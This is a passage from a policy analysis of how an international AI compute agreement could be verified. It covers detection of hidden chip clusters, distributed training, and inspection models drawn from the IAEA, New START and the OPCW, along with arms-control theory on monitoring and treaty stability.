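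Construction would be easier to see. The servers need pressure vessels, which come from a small number of large shipyards. They also need a power cable from the shore. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20–30 of them can handle power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions.

Repairs are an even bigger obstacle to running a cluster in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many network faults require someone to unplug a part or clean it, which nobody can do inside the capsule. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheating state would more likely build underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building.

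### Electricity, money and signals

A disguised data centre still needs electricity, and it draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst with the utility's records could list every steady load above 10 MW and compare the list with the declared sites.

The list would include many innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. The method works best in combination with images, because a building that looks like a small warehouse but uses 10 MW at three in the morning needs an explanation.

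The utility belongs to, or at least answers to, the country under suspicion, so a rival would need that country's cooperation to see the records. A state could also generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. A site with its own reactor wouldn't show up on an electricity bill, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.

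Customs and bank records can help show how the chips arrived. At $40,000 each including servers, 100,000 chips cost $4 billion, and moving that much money through front companies takes some effort. But customs forms contain only what the shipper declared, and a government can pay from a secret budget. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial investigators. Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only Wasil and colleagues' list and Scher and Thiergart's paper include financial intelligence.

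Intercepting a cluster's communications is not a very promising way to find it, because the huge amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay inside the building. The outside connection carries only occasional downloads and updates, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. An intelligence agency may learn more from the emails of the people who ordered the chips.

The fans and cooling compressors at underground sites also produce vibrations. Sensors can detect these only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't be used to search a whole country. The operator can reduce the vibrations by mounting the machines on dampers.

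### People who know about the cluster

A hidden cluster needs electricians, network engineers, guards and researchers, and any of them could reveal it. Baker and colleagues favour whistle-blower programmes with a narrow scope and a confidential channel, so that an employee can report a violation without publishing other secrets. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have various kinds of human sources in place within a year.

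Their value depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people know what the building is for. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99^200 = about 87%

If each has a 0.1% chance, the result is about 18%. A government would choose staff for their loyalty, keep most of them ignorant of the building's purpose and threaten anyone who talked, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth. Employees would also need a safe way to contact someone outside the country, and perhaps a way to get their families out.

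Even if nobody volunteers information, inspectors could look for undeclared clusters by questioning engineers separately about where they worked last year and what they built, then checking their answers for contradictions. Someone who claims to have worked at a declared site should be able to describe its layout. Baker and colleagues are unsure how often people trained to lie would go undetected, and warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors.

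AI researchers may be the most useful people to track, because relatively few can advance the frontier. *The Closing Window* argues that a government would have trouble recruiting the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. This obstacle is smaller if the project only needs to copy published methods, and it would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

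Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the other side's consent. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI floods other channels with disinformation and noise. But a rival could also use AI to fabricate a tip about a cluster that doesn't exist, along with convincing documents to support it, so agencies would have to check tips against images, power use and the ledger before making an accusation.

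Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) used public documents to identify more Chinese data-centre capacity than the official targets. Strider sells intelligence services, so it benefits from such findings, but the report suggests that outsiders don't have to rely on a government's own totals. Public documents are much less likely to reveal a project that never published a tender or a building permit.

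### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they think nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The million or so chips missing from the world ledger put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

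How much this matters depends on the compute limit. The times in the table assume that the chips run at 40% of an H100's peak speed:

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 290 days | 3 days |
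| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 79 years | 290 days |

Under a limit of 10^26, the clusters that satellites are likely to miss are too slow to be much use to a cheat, but a cluster the size of a shipping container could exceed a limit of 10^24 in less than a year. The 10 MW figure comes from one piece of open research, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

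The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much compute China could divert to a secret project under the group's proposed agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* puts it at between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. Of today's 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal, that both governments act competently, and that the United States finds no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain, so the range is best read as an informed guess.

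Nobody has measured how often any of these methods would detect a cluster that a state is trying to hide. To illustrate with invented numbers, if satellites had a 50% chance of finding a site, power records 40% and human sources 30%, the three together would have a 79% chance if they failed independently. A state that built underground and generated its own power might defeat both satellites and power records, leaving only the 30% chance from human sources.

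The detection rate also determines how reassuring an unsuccessful search is. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden cluster. If a search with a 79% chance of detecting such a cluster finds nothing, that estimate should fall to about 5%. If the search had only a 30% chance, the estimate should fall to about 15%.

### Training across many small sites

A developer could train one model on chips spread across many sites, such as 100 rented industrial units with 1,000 H100s in each. Each site would draw about a megawatt, too little for satellites to pick out reliably, but together they would have the speed of a 100,000-chip cluster.

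The difficulty used to be communication between the sites. DiLoCo makes this much easier by letting each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had made distributed training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. *The Closing Window* cites further papers from 2026, including one by Charles and colleagues reporting that this kind of training scales reliably to larger models and one by Douillard and colleagues presenting a version designed to survive hardware failures.

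A rough calculation suggests that bandwidth may not prevent cheating for long. At two bytes per parameter, an update for a model with one trillion parameters is about 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in about 27 minutes. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, they work for 83 minutes between exchanges. They would spend about a quarter of their time waiting, or less if they compressed the updates or kept training during the transfer. None of these papers shows that anyone has secretly trained a frontier model this way. A hundred sites would also have many more faults to deal with than a single site.

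A rule that applies only to large clusters would miss such a project. The parties could count all the chips one owner controls as a single cluster, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but inspectors would still have to find the sites and connect them to that owner. *The Closing Window* considers several other responses. Governments could lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, but that would mean inspecting many more sites. Internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, such as many small sites sending similar amounts of data at regular intervals, but a competent operator might disguise the pattern.

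It also suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. At 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimiser state, that can hold a model with about 100 billion parameters, before allowing for the memory that the calculations need. A cap would therefore stop each small site from training a very large model in the ordinary way, unless researchers found a good way to split the model between sites.

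Spreading chips across many sites also has disadvantages for a cheat. If inspectors had a 2% chance of discovering each site, they would have an 87% chance of discovering at least one of 100. More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and deliveries. Finding 1,000 chips in one warehouse would give inspectors good reason to investigate further, though it would not prove that the other 99 sites existed.

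The ledger works equally well for finding that 100,000 chips are missing whether they are in one building or spread across a hundred. Scher and Thiergart say that tracking chips is crucial for governing AI because all AI development runs on them.

### Whether delay makes the search harder

*The Closing Window* argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait too long. Chips are spreading to more countries through smuggling and ordinary sales. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it begins, or refuse to let anyone look inside military data centres. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year, so the parties would have to keep lowering the compute limit. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of hardware as difficult.

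There is good evidence that the leading clusters are becoming easier to see. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the most powerful cluster needed about 300 MW in March 2025. By November 2026, the largest site had more than three times that capacity. If the study's trends continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 GW, as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce, and could not be disguised as an ordinary commercial building.

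Barnett accepts that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but he is concerned about the absolute number of chips elsewhere. If 5% of 20 million chips are outside the large sites, verifiers have to find a million. If the stock grows to 100 million and the share falls to 2%, they have to find two million, even though the industry has become more concentrated.

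Algorithmic progress makes this worse because it reduces the compute needed to train a given model. At the low estimate, a factor of 3 a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. About 740 H100s could train it in 145 days, using roughly a megawatt of power. At the high estimate, a single H100 could train it in two weeks, and there would be little point in searching for clusters.

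The growth of the largest sites is more reassuring if the aim is to stop a rival from secretly overtaking everyone else. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips has about 7% of the capacity of a site with 1.4 million. A reply in the *Additional research for Plan A* discussion makes the related point that algorithms leak to secret projects but chips don't. Plan A would therefore let declared compute grow while tightly restricting new algorithms, so that a hidden project fell further behind. But verifiers would then have to check what researchers were working on, which may be harder than counting chips.

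The argument about delay seems mostly right for a fixed ban on dangerous models. The largest sites may be impossible to hide in 2030, but by then a violation might not require a site that large. Barnett recommends finding existing stockpiles now and steering small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of owning them. Records of new sales would also help, but they wouldn't help locate the million or so chips already unaccounted for.

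## Who could inspect a rival's data centres

A ledger of chips is only useful if someone can check it against the machines in the data centres. Under a compute agreement, the inspectors would come from a rival state, or from a body the rival helps to run, and would enter buildings that hold some of the owner's most valuable secrets. States have accepted similar inspections to check limits on nuclear and chemical weapons. Those arrangements differ in who employs the inspectors, how much warning the host gets and who decides whether there was a violation.

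### Three existing models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Each plant files an itemised list of its material, with the quantity, form and location. The agency adds arrivals to the opening stock, subtracts departures and compares the result with what its inspectors find. It also compares the state's reports with open sources and information from other states, so a false entry has to fit several other records to go unnoticed (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 seals, according to the notes to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

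The agency plans its routine inspections according to the type of plant and how much material it handles. If its information is insufficient, it can seek a special inspection, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains. An Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places at shorter notice, but states don't have to sign one.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range nuclear weapons without creating an inspection agency. Each country sent its own inspectors to the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year and notified each other when they moved or scrapped a weapon. Inspectors at a base could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design.

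The two countries paused these visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2022, Russia refused to restart them, and in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, after more than a third of its 15 years had passed without inspections.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visits declared chemical plants. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. But it can limit inspectors' access by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting them choose only a few rooms at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it has to try to address their concern another way. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention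 took effect in 1997, probably because a demand amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

| | IAEA safeguards | New START | OPCW challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Agency staff | Up to ten from the other country | Agency staff |
| Staff and budget | About 2,500 staff in all; roughly €150 million a year for safeguards | No joint staff or budget | About 500 staff and €80 million a year in all |
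| Notice | Usually 24 hours to a week; as little as two hours under the Additional Protocol | At least 32 hours | At least 12 hours, then up to 108 hours before entry |
| Tools | Measuring instruments, seals, cameras, sampling kits | Agreed tools, including radiation detectors | Approved instruments and sampling kits |
| Who judges a dispute | A board of 35 states, which can go to the UN Security Council | A joint commission with no outside referee | A council of 41 states, then all members |

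### A visit to a site with 100,000 chips

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers. The operator would file what Krawec calls a hardware inventory report, a confidential list of the site's chips, servers, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. If the previous list had 98,000 chips, and the operator has since installed 3,000 and removed 1,000, inspectors should find exactly 100,000. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which sticks to pipes and can't be measured without some error.

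At two minutes per server, reading every label would take about 417 hours. A team of ten, the most New START allowed, could do it in just over five working days. Checking a random sample of 300, enough for a 95% chance of noticing if 1% were missing, would take the same team about an hour. To find machines that aren't on the list, the inspectors would also have to walk through every hall, choose servers there and look them up on the list.

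A label proves little by itself, since the operator could move it to another machine. If inspectors trusted the chips' signing keys, they could open some of the servers and have the chips sign a random number. *Verification for International AI Governance* mentions a cruder method, in which inspectors put glitter glue on a machine and photograph it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is hard to copy, so on the next visit inspectors can compare the pattern with the photograph to check whether the machine is the same.

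New START's 32 hours of notice would be tolerable for counting chips. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kg, so the servers holding 20,000 chips weigh about 325 tonnes, and the operator would have to move 78 of them an hour to clear them out in time. But the operator could stop a forbidden job and wipe the memory in minutes, so even two hours of notice would be too long to catch the job in progress.

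Seals could show whether anyone had opened a server since the last visit. Sealing all 12,500 servers would take more than half as many seals as there are at the world's nuclear facilities, and repairs would often break them. If 1% of the chips failed each year, technicians would have to open about three servers a day. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests having an inspector watch such repairs, though nobody has measured how much that would slow the operator down. At a site this large, inspectors would probably have to live nearby.

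Cameras at the gates and loading bays could record any servers that came or went. Scher and Thiergart also suggest pointing cameras at the chips inside, and think inspectors would more likely install their own than rely on the operator's. The pictures would show whether someone added a cable or swapped a server, but not what the chips were calculating.

The host would have less to fear from an inspection of a data centre than from one of a missile base. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that inspectors using only their senses would see little beyond the layout, equipment and connections they came to see. It advises governments not to put AI chips in the same buildings as military hardware. The paper's argument seems right about passive observation, but an inspector could also plant a device, so the host would want to search the team's tools and escort the team everywhere.

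### Visits in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. In 2024 they estimated that governments could start counting chips and checking their identities within a year, and jointly monitor the gates of data centres within two. Locating chips by signal delay would take two to four years, mainly because the chips' keys may not be secure enough against a state. Inspectors inside a data centre could see where the chips are without relying on those keys.

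Visits could also help enforce limits on bandwidth between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, which would divide the site in the example into about 780 groups. A hidden run on 20,000 chips would need fast cables between about 156 groups, so inspectors who traced the cables of 14 randomly chosen groups would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one such cable. The cameras would have to catch anyone who plugged in the cables after the inspectors left. Neither the inspections nor the cameras would require access to the operator's code.

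Inspectors would have to trace every cable that passes through the building's outer wall, because even one unlisted fibre matters and sampling could miss it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did the work for their paper, says in its *Summary* that visits modelled on the START nuclear treaties could begin "almost immediately" with current technology. Negotiators would still have to write the rules, and the verification protocol of the 1991 START treaty ran to 500 pages.

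Inspecting millions of chips in full at short intervals is also infeasible, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*. The paper proposes using human inspectors for a thorough first check, for repairs and challenges, and for random visits. Scher and Thiergart would reduce the work by moving chips into fewer buildings, where different companies could still own and use them.

Avellar proposes video tours for export controls, in which the company connects to a secure platform on a scheduled day. Such tours could follow up an earlier visit, but a rival state would have good reason to prefer cameras that its own inspectors had installed.

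The draft treaty on superintelligence would require the operator to switch the chips off under inspection if no verification method gave enough assurance. A country would therefore have to accept supervision to keep using them.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure the isotopes in a sample. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" without an equivalent measurement would copy the institution without its source of knowledge. Traces of enriched uranium can stay on a surface for years, but a chip used for a forbidden training run last month looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

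*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI verification with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Inspectors used radiation detectors to tell them apart. No instrument can similarly tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one. This is less of a problem for a compute limit, because the number of chips, their power consumption and their network traffic are physical quantities. However, there is no such measurement of how much compute went into a particular model.

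Another difference is that a compute agreement would have to work first in the United States and China, where the IAEA carries out few of its inspections. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets these two and three other states keep nuclear weapons, and all five accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Most of the agency's inspections take place in countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons.

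Ansari points out that the IAEA works with states' consent and can't enforce its findings. As a last resort, its board can refer a violation to the Security Council, but that would fail too because the United States and China can both veto action there. The optional Additional Protocol is also a poor model, because the states that worry others most can decline it.

The IAEA uses a fixed threshold for plutonium. It treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month. That deadline would be barely adequate for a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, and too slow for the largest sites. As sites grow and algorithms improve, the inspecting body would need authority to change its thresholds and timetable without a new treaty each time.

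### The Oxford Martin design

Visits can't show what the chips calculated, so *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes combining them with equipment that can. Ben Harack and colleagues wrote the paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train models across many small sites and that a treaty would have to cover secret military work.

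Single-purpose recording devices in the operator's data centre, such as the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues later designed, would send hashes of the traffic to the verifier. Inspectors would check the building and its equipment at the start, and sensors would then monitor for tampering.

When the verifier wanted to check a record, the operator would encrypt the original data and send it to a second data centre in a neutral country. The verifier would send its tests there and could keep parts of them secret. The centre would release only the verdict and then delete the data.

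A third state or an international body would run this neutral centre. Both rivals would help build and guard it, and nothing would enter or leave unless they both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the building. Shared control seems fairer than having the verifier guard the computers, as Baker and colleagues propose, but it also lets either side stall a test by withholding consent.

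Harack and colleagues would build the recording devices from older, simpler chips, which are easier to inspect than modern AI chips. The two sides could test finished devices or manufacture them together. American and Soviet engineers cooperated similarly on nuclear verification during the Cold War. The developers could also publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws.

But a neutral centre doesn't entirely solve the problem of trusting chips, because it needs modern AI chips with confidential computing to re-run parts of large models. A back door in those chips could leak the operator's data or falsify the verdict. If the building had no outside connection, leaking data would be much harder, but a false verdict would still be possible. Running important tests in several neutral centres with chips from different makers might help. Harack and colleagues also suggest several centres,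 but their reason is to prevent any host country from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown.

They estimate that the recording devices might take as little as several months of focused work. They think the whole system could be ready in a few years if governments made a serious effort, and their summary chart assumes five. They also say that the neutral centre's security problems have "no publicly-known robust solutions", and that finding out whether such a centre is possible matters a great deal for the future of AI verification. So the estimate is more a judgement that nothing known rules the system out than a construction schedule.

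Even if the design worked, some cases would be hard to handle. A model that uses the internet while it works could send or receive data that the re-run can't reproduce. Military sites are another hard case, because a state may not want to reveal where they are. For such sites, Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in a shipping container, which inspectors would examine and seal before the owner moved it to a secret location. The container would keep sending proof that nobody had opened it, and the owner would have to bring it back for inspection if the signal stopped. An unscrupulous verifier might still find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing when its sensors reacted.

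Automated tests may also give an unclear result. Harack and colleagues would then let a human assessor examine selected evidence inside the neutral centre and report only yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. A person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, so the assessor might have to accept a ban on working for a government or AI company for some years. In extreme cases, the assessor might have to live in an isolated facility, though Harack and colleagues doubt that many situations would justify this.

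### What an inspecting body would need

These arrangements suggest seven requirements for whoever does the work:

1. Legal access. Each government needs a law that makes private owners admit foreign inspectors. Exceptions can empty such a law of meaning. The American act that implements the chemical weapons convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.
2. Cleared and competent inspectors. They have to be able to trace a network and recognise a disguised server. Many of the best candidates work for AI companies or their suppliers, so there should be limits on whom they work for afterwards. The host should be able to reject individuals, as it can with the IAEA, but not the whole team.
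3. Equipment that both sides accept. Inspectors could bring two identical copies of each tool and let the host choose one at random to take apart.
4. Secrecy rules. These would cover what inspectors may photograph, who reads their reports and how long anyone keeps the records.
5. An alarm and appeals procedure. The operator needs a deadline for explaining an anomaly, and someone has to rule on the explanation.
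6. Funding that doesn't depend on the inspected party's goodwill.
7. Limits on abuse. New START's cap of 18 visits a year kept either side from harassing the other. The OPCW's council can also block a frivolous challenge by a three-quarters vote.

Hosts have good reason to worry that rivals will use inspections to spy on them. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. Even a rumour of similar spying could end data-centre inspections.

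Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At ten full-time inspectors per 100,000 chips, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would need about 2,000 inspectors. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the total would be about $600 million a year. That is more than three times what the IAEA spends on safeguards, but less than 0.1% of what the chips would cost at $40,000 each.

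The appeals procedure is probably the hardest part to design. An operator might have two days to explain an alarm, after which the evidence would go to the neutral centre. If the result was still unclear, a joint commission like New START's could only discuss it, and a vote of member states could settle it on political grounds. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover what should happen after a violation is discovered, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may hold up verification sooner than technical ones.

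### Four candidates

National teams could start soonest, because the American and Chinese governments already have cleared staff. Each would also work hard to catch the other cheating. A national team can act on secret intelligence without revealing its source, while Harack and colleagues note that governments are reluctant to share such intelligence with international bodies because it could expose their sources. But the host would treat every visitor as a possible spy, other countries would have little reason to accept the findings, and the visits could stop when relations got worse, as New START inspections did.

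A new agency would suit an agreement among many states, because it could apply the same rules to all of them and keep a permanent record. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the UN would convene and the United States and China would agree on in an initial version by 2028. Krawec rates hardware inventory reports as low in feasibility for now because no central body exists that could demand them. But an agency would need years to hire people, and its members' rivalries would continue on its board.

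Several countries have AI safety institutes, whose staff know how to test models but have less experience of counting servers or tracing cables. The institutes belong to governments, so using them would usually mean indirect verification, in which each country checks its own companies and other countries review those checks. Harack and colleagues compare this to civil aviation, and to the Financial Action Task Force, whose members send experts to review one another's controls on money laundering. Operators would like this because fewer foreigners would see their secrets, but a rival would get weaker evidence. The international network of institutes that the United States and nine other members launched in November 2024 did not include China.

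Private auditors could probably expand fastest, and many already know data centres well. They would be useful for routine counts if the inspecting body chose and paid them, since auditors hired by the operator would have a reason to avoid awkward findings. But even an independent firm has a nationality, and its staff must obey some government, so neither rival is likely to let such a firm decide whether the other has broken a treaty.

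Several of them could share the work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several proposals would combine features of different institutions, and that AI governance may end up divided among overlapping bodies. Under a US-China agreement, national teams could visit the sites while a small joint body kept the records and ran the neutral centre. If more countries joined, that body could hire its own inspectors and use auditors for low-risk sites.

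Either government could still shut inspectors out, which is how New START's inspections ended. Harack and colleagues suggest that both could gradually move some of their chips to neutral data centres. A government that left the agreement would risk losing the use of those chips, so it would have more to lose by leaving as it moved more of them.

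## Whether verification has to come before a treaty

No state has yet used network taps, tamper-proof chip enclosures or a neutral test centre to check a rival's data centres. Many people conclude that a limit on AI compute has to wait until such tools are ready. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that limits its own AI projects loses ground if its rival secretly doesn't.
2. Cheating on a compute limit is hard to see from outside.
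3. No state will therefore sign until it can check that the other is complying.
4. The tools for checking must therefore exist before the treaty does.

The first step, as *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) puts it, is that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently sure that the other is constrained too. The second step is mostly right, especially for hidden clusters. The last two are more doubtful, because states have signed agreements they couldn't check, and have sometimes worked out verification methods afterwards.

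### What monitoring has to achieve

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals keep paying for weapons when a mutual limit would leave both better off. They argue that letting a rival inspect can itself be dangerous. Fear of secret cheating alone can't explain the arming, because a state could dispel that fear by allowing inspections.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. A deal deters cheating if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain. Leaving out the discount that states apply to the future, the condition is:

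(s + d × (1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects the arming if it hasn't yet succeeded. V is what the cheater loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying.

As an invented example, suppose s is 10%, k is 1, V is 10 and G is 50. The right-hand side is then 4, so monitoring has to detect cheating at least 33% of the time. If the gain from successful cheating doubles to 100, the required rate rises to 89%. If the value of the treaty doubles too, the rate falls to 39%. How much verification a treaty needs therefore depends partly on how much both sides want it. Governments could accept weaker checks if they feared a catastrophe from unrestrained AI.

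Coe and Vaynman call an agreement "closed" if each side relies on its own intelligence, and "open" if the inspected state cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors. Openness can endanger the inspected state. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it, and their government might then prefer attacking to keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of openness is enough to deter cheating and still safe for the inspected state.

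If inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible in the model, even when a cheat could arm quickly and the other side could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would see the arming start and respond as fast as it would without a deal, so it would be no worse off. The main obstacle in this theory is therefore the militarily useful information that inspectors pick up.

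By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. But it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. They didn't expect to find much direct evidence because Iraq had been so good at concealment. A state with no hidden clusters could face the same suspicion if it refused to open its military sites.

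### Technology that looks the same in civilian and military use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends this theory to technologies with both civilian and military uses. It rates 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on two properties. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they are more likely to see unrelated secrets when integration is high.

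| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accept intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without studying its inner workings, which few states would allow. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technology instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

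If a compute limit applies to every training run above 10^26 FLOP, inspectors have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, which may differ only in total compute. They don't have to decide whether a model is military.

Chips are easier to control than models. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from their civilian counterparts. AI chips are also bulky in large numbers, but they look the same whatever they calculate. A cap on the number of chips therefore seems mostly outside the dead zone, while a cap on the compute used for each model is much closer to it.

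Data centres also hold model weights and training methods that a rival would like to copy. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for closed states and at military-run sites. By that reasoning, China might worry more about what inspections would reveal in general, while the United States has more AI secrets to lose as long as its developers lead.

Better tools could change these ratings, because Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring methods constant in their theory. The gateway that gives a verifier only hashes is meant to detect more while disclosing less. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party prove it ran the right code on the right data without revealing the data. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also argues that cryptography can prove what happened without revealing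 weights or data. These methods are promising for work on declared models, but they don't help with hidden clusters.

### Time to respond

Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of monitoring as negligible, but Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats it as central and adds that a treaty can become harder to keep over time. In Gan's model, two countries pause the development of more capable AI but keep installing chips. As the pause goes on, a country that cheats can use more compute to catch up, so the other has less time to respond and needs to monitor more closely.

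In the main example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.74 months. In month 18.9, the time needed falls below 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones this point to month 31.8, while doubling the cost leaves the countries with no workable agreement even at the start.

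These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. If an agreement also capped the number of chips, the dates should be later. The model is still a reason to develop cheaper tools, even if today's are good enough when an agreement is signed, because the agreement may need them two years later.

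### Nuclear test bans

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958. They could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water with their own instruments. Small underground explosions were harder to identify, because distant seismometers couldn't always tell them from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered no more than three.

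The three governments dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished the rest in less than two weeks of talks that July. This was a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's sense. It reduced radioactive fallout, but more than 1,000 underground tests followed. A compute treaty that covered only what satellites can see might similarly lead developers to move their work into smaller buildings.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It closely parallels a compute threshold because the dispute was about measuring a total. American officials put the error in their seismic estimates at about a factor of two, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 300. The bedrock under the main Soviet test site also carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so estimates based on Nevada figures overstated the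 size of Soviet explosions.

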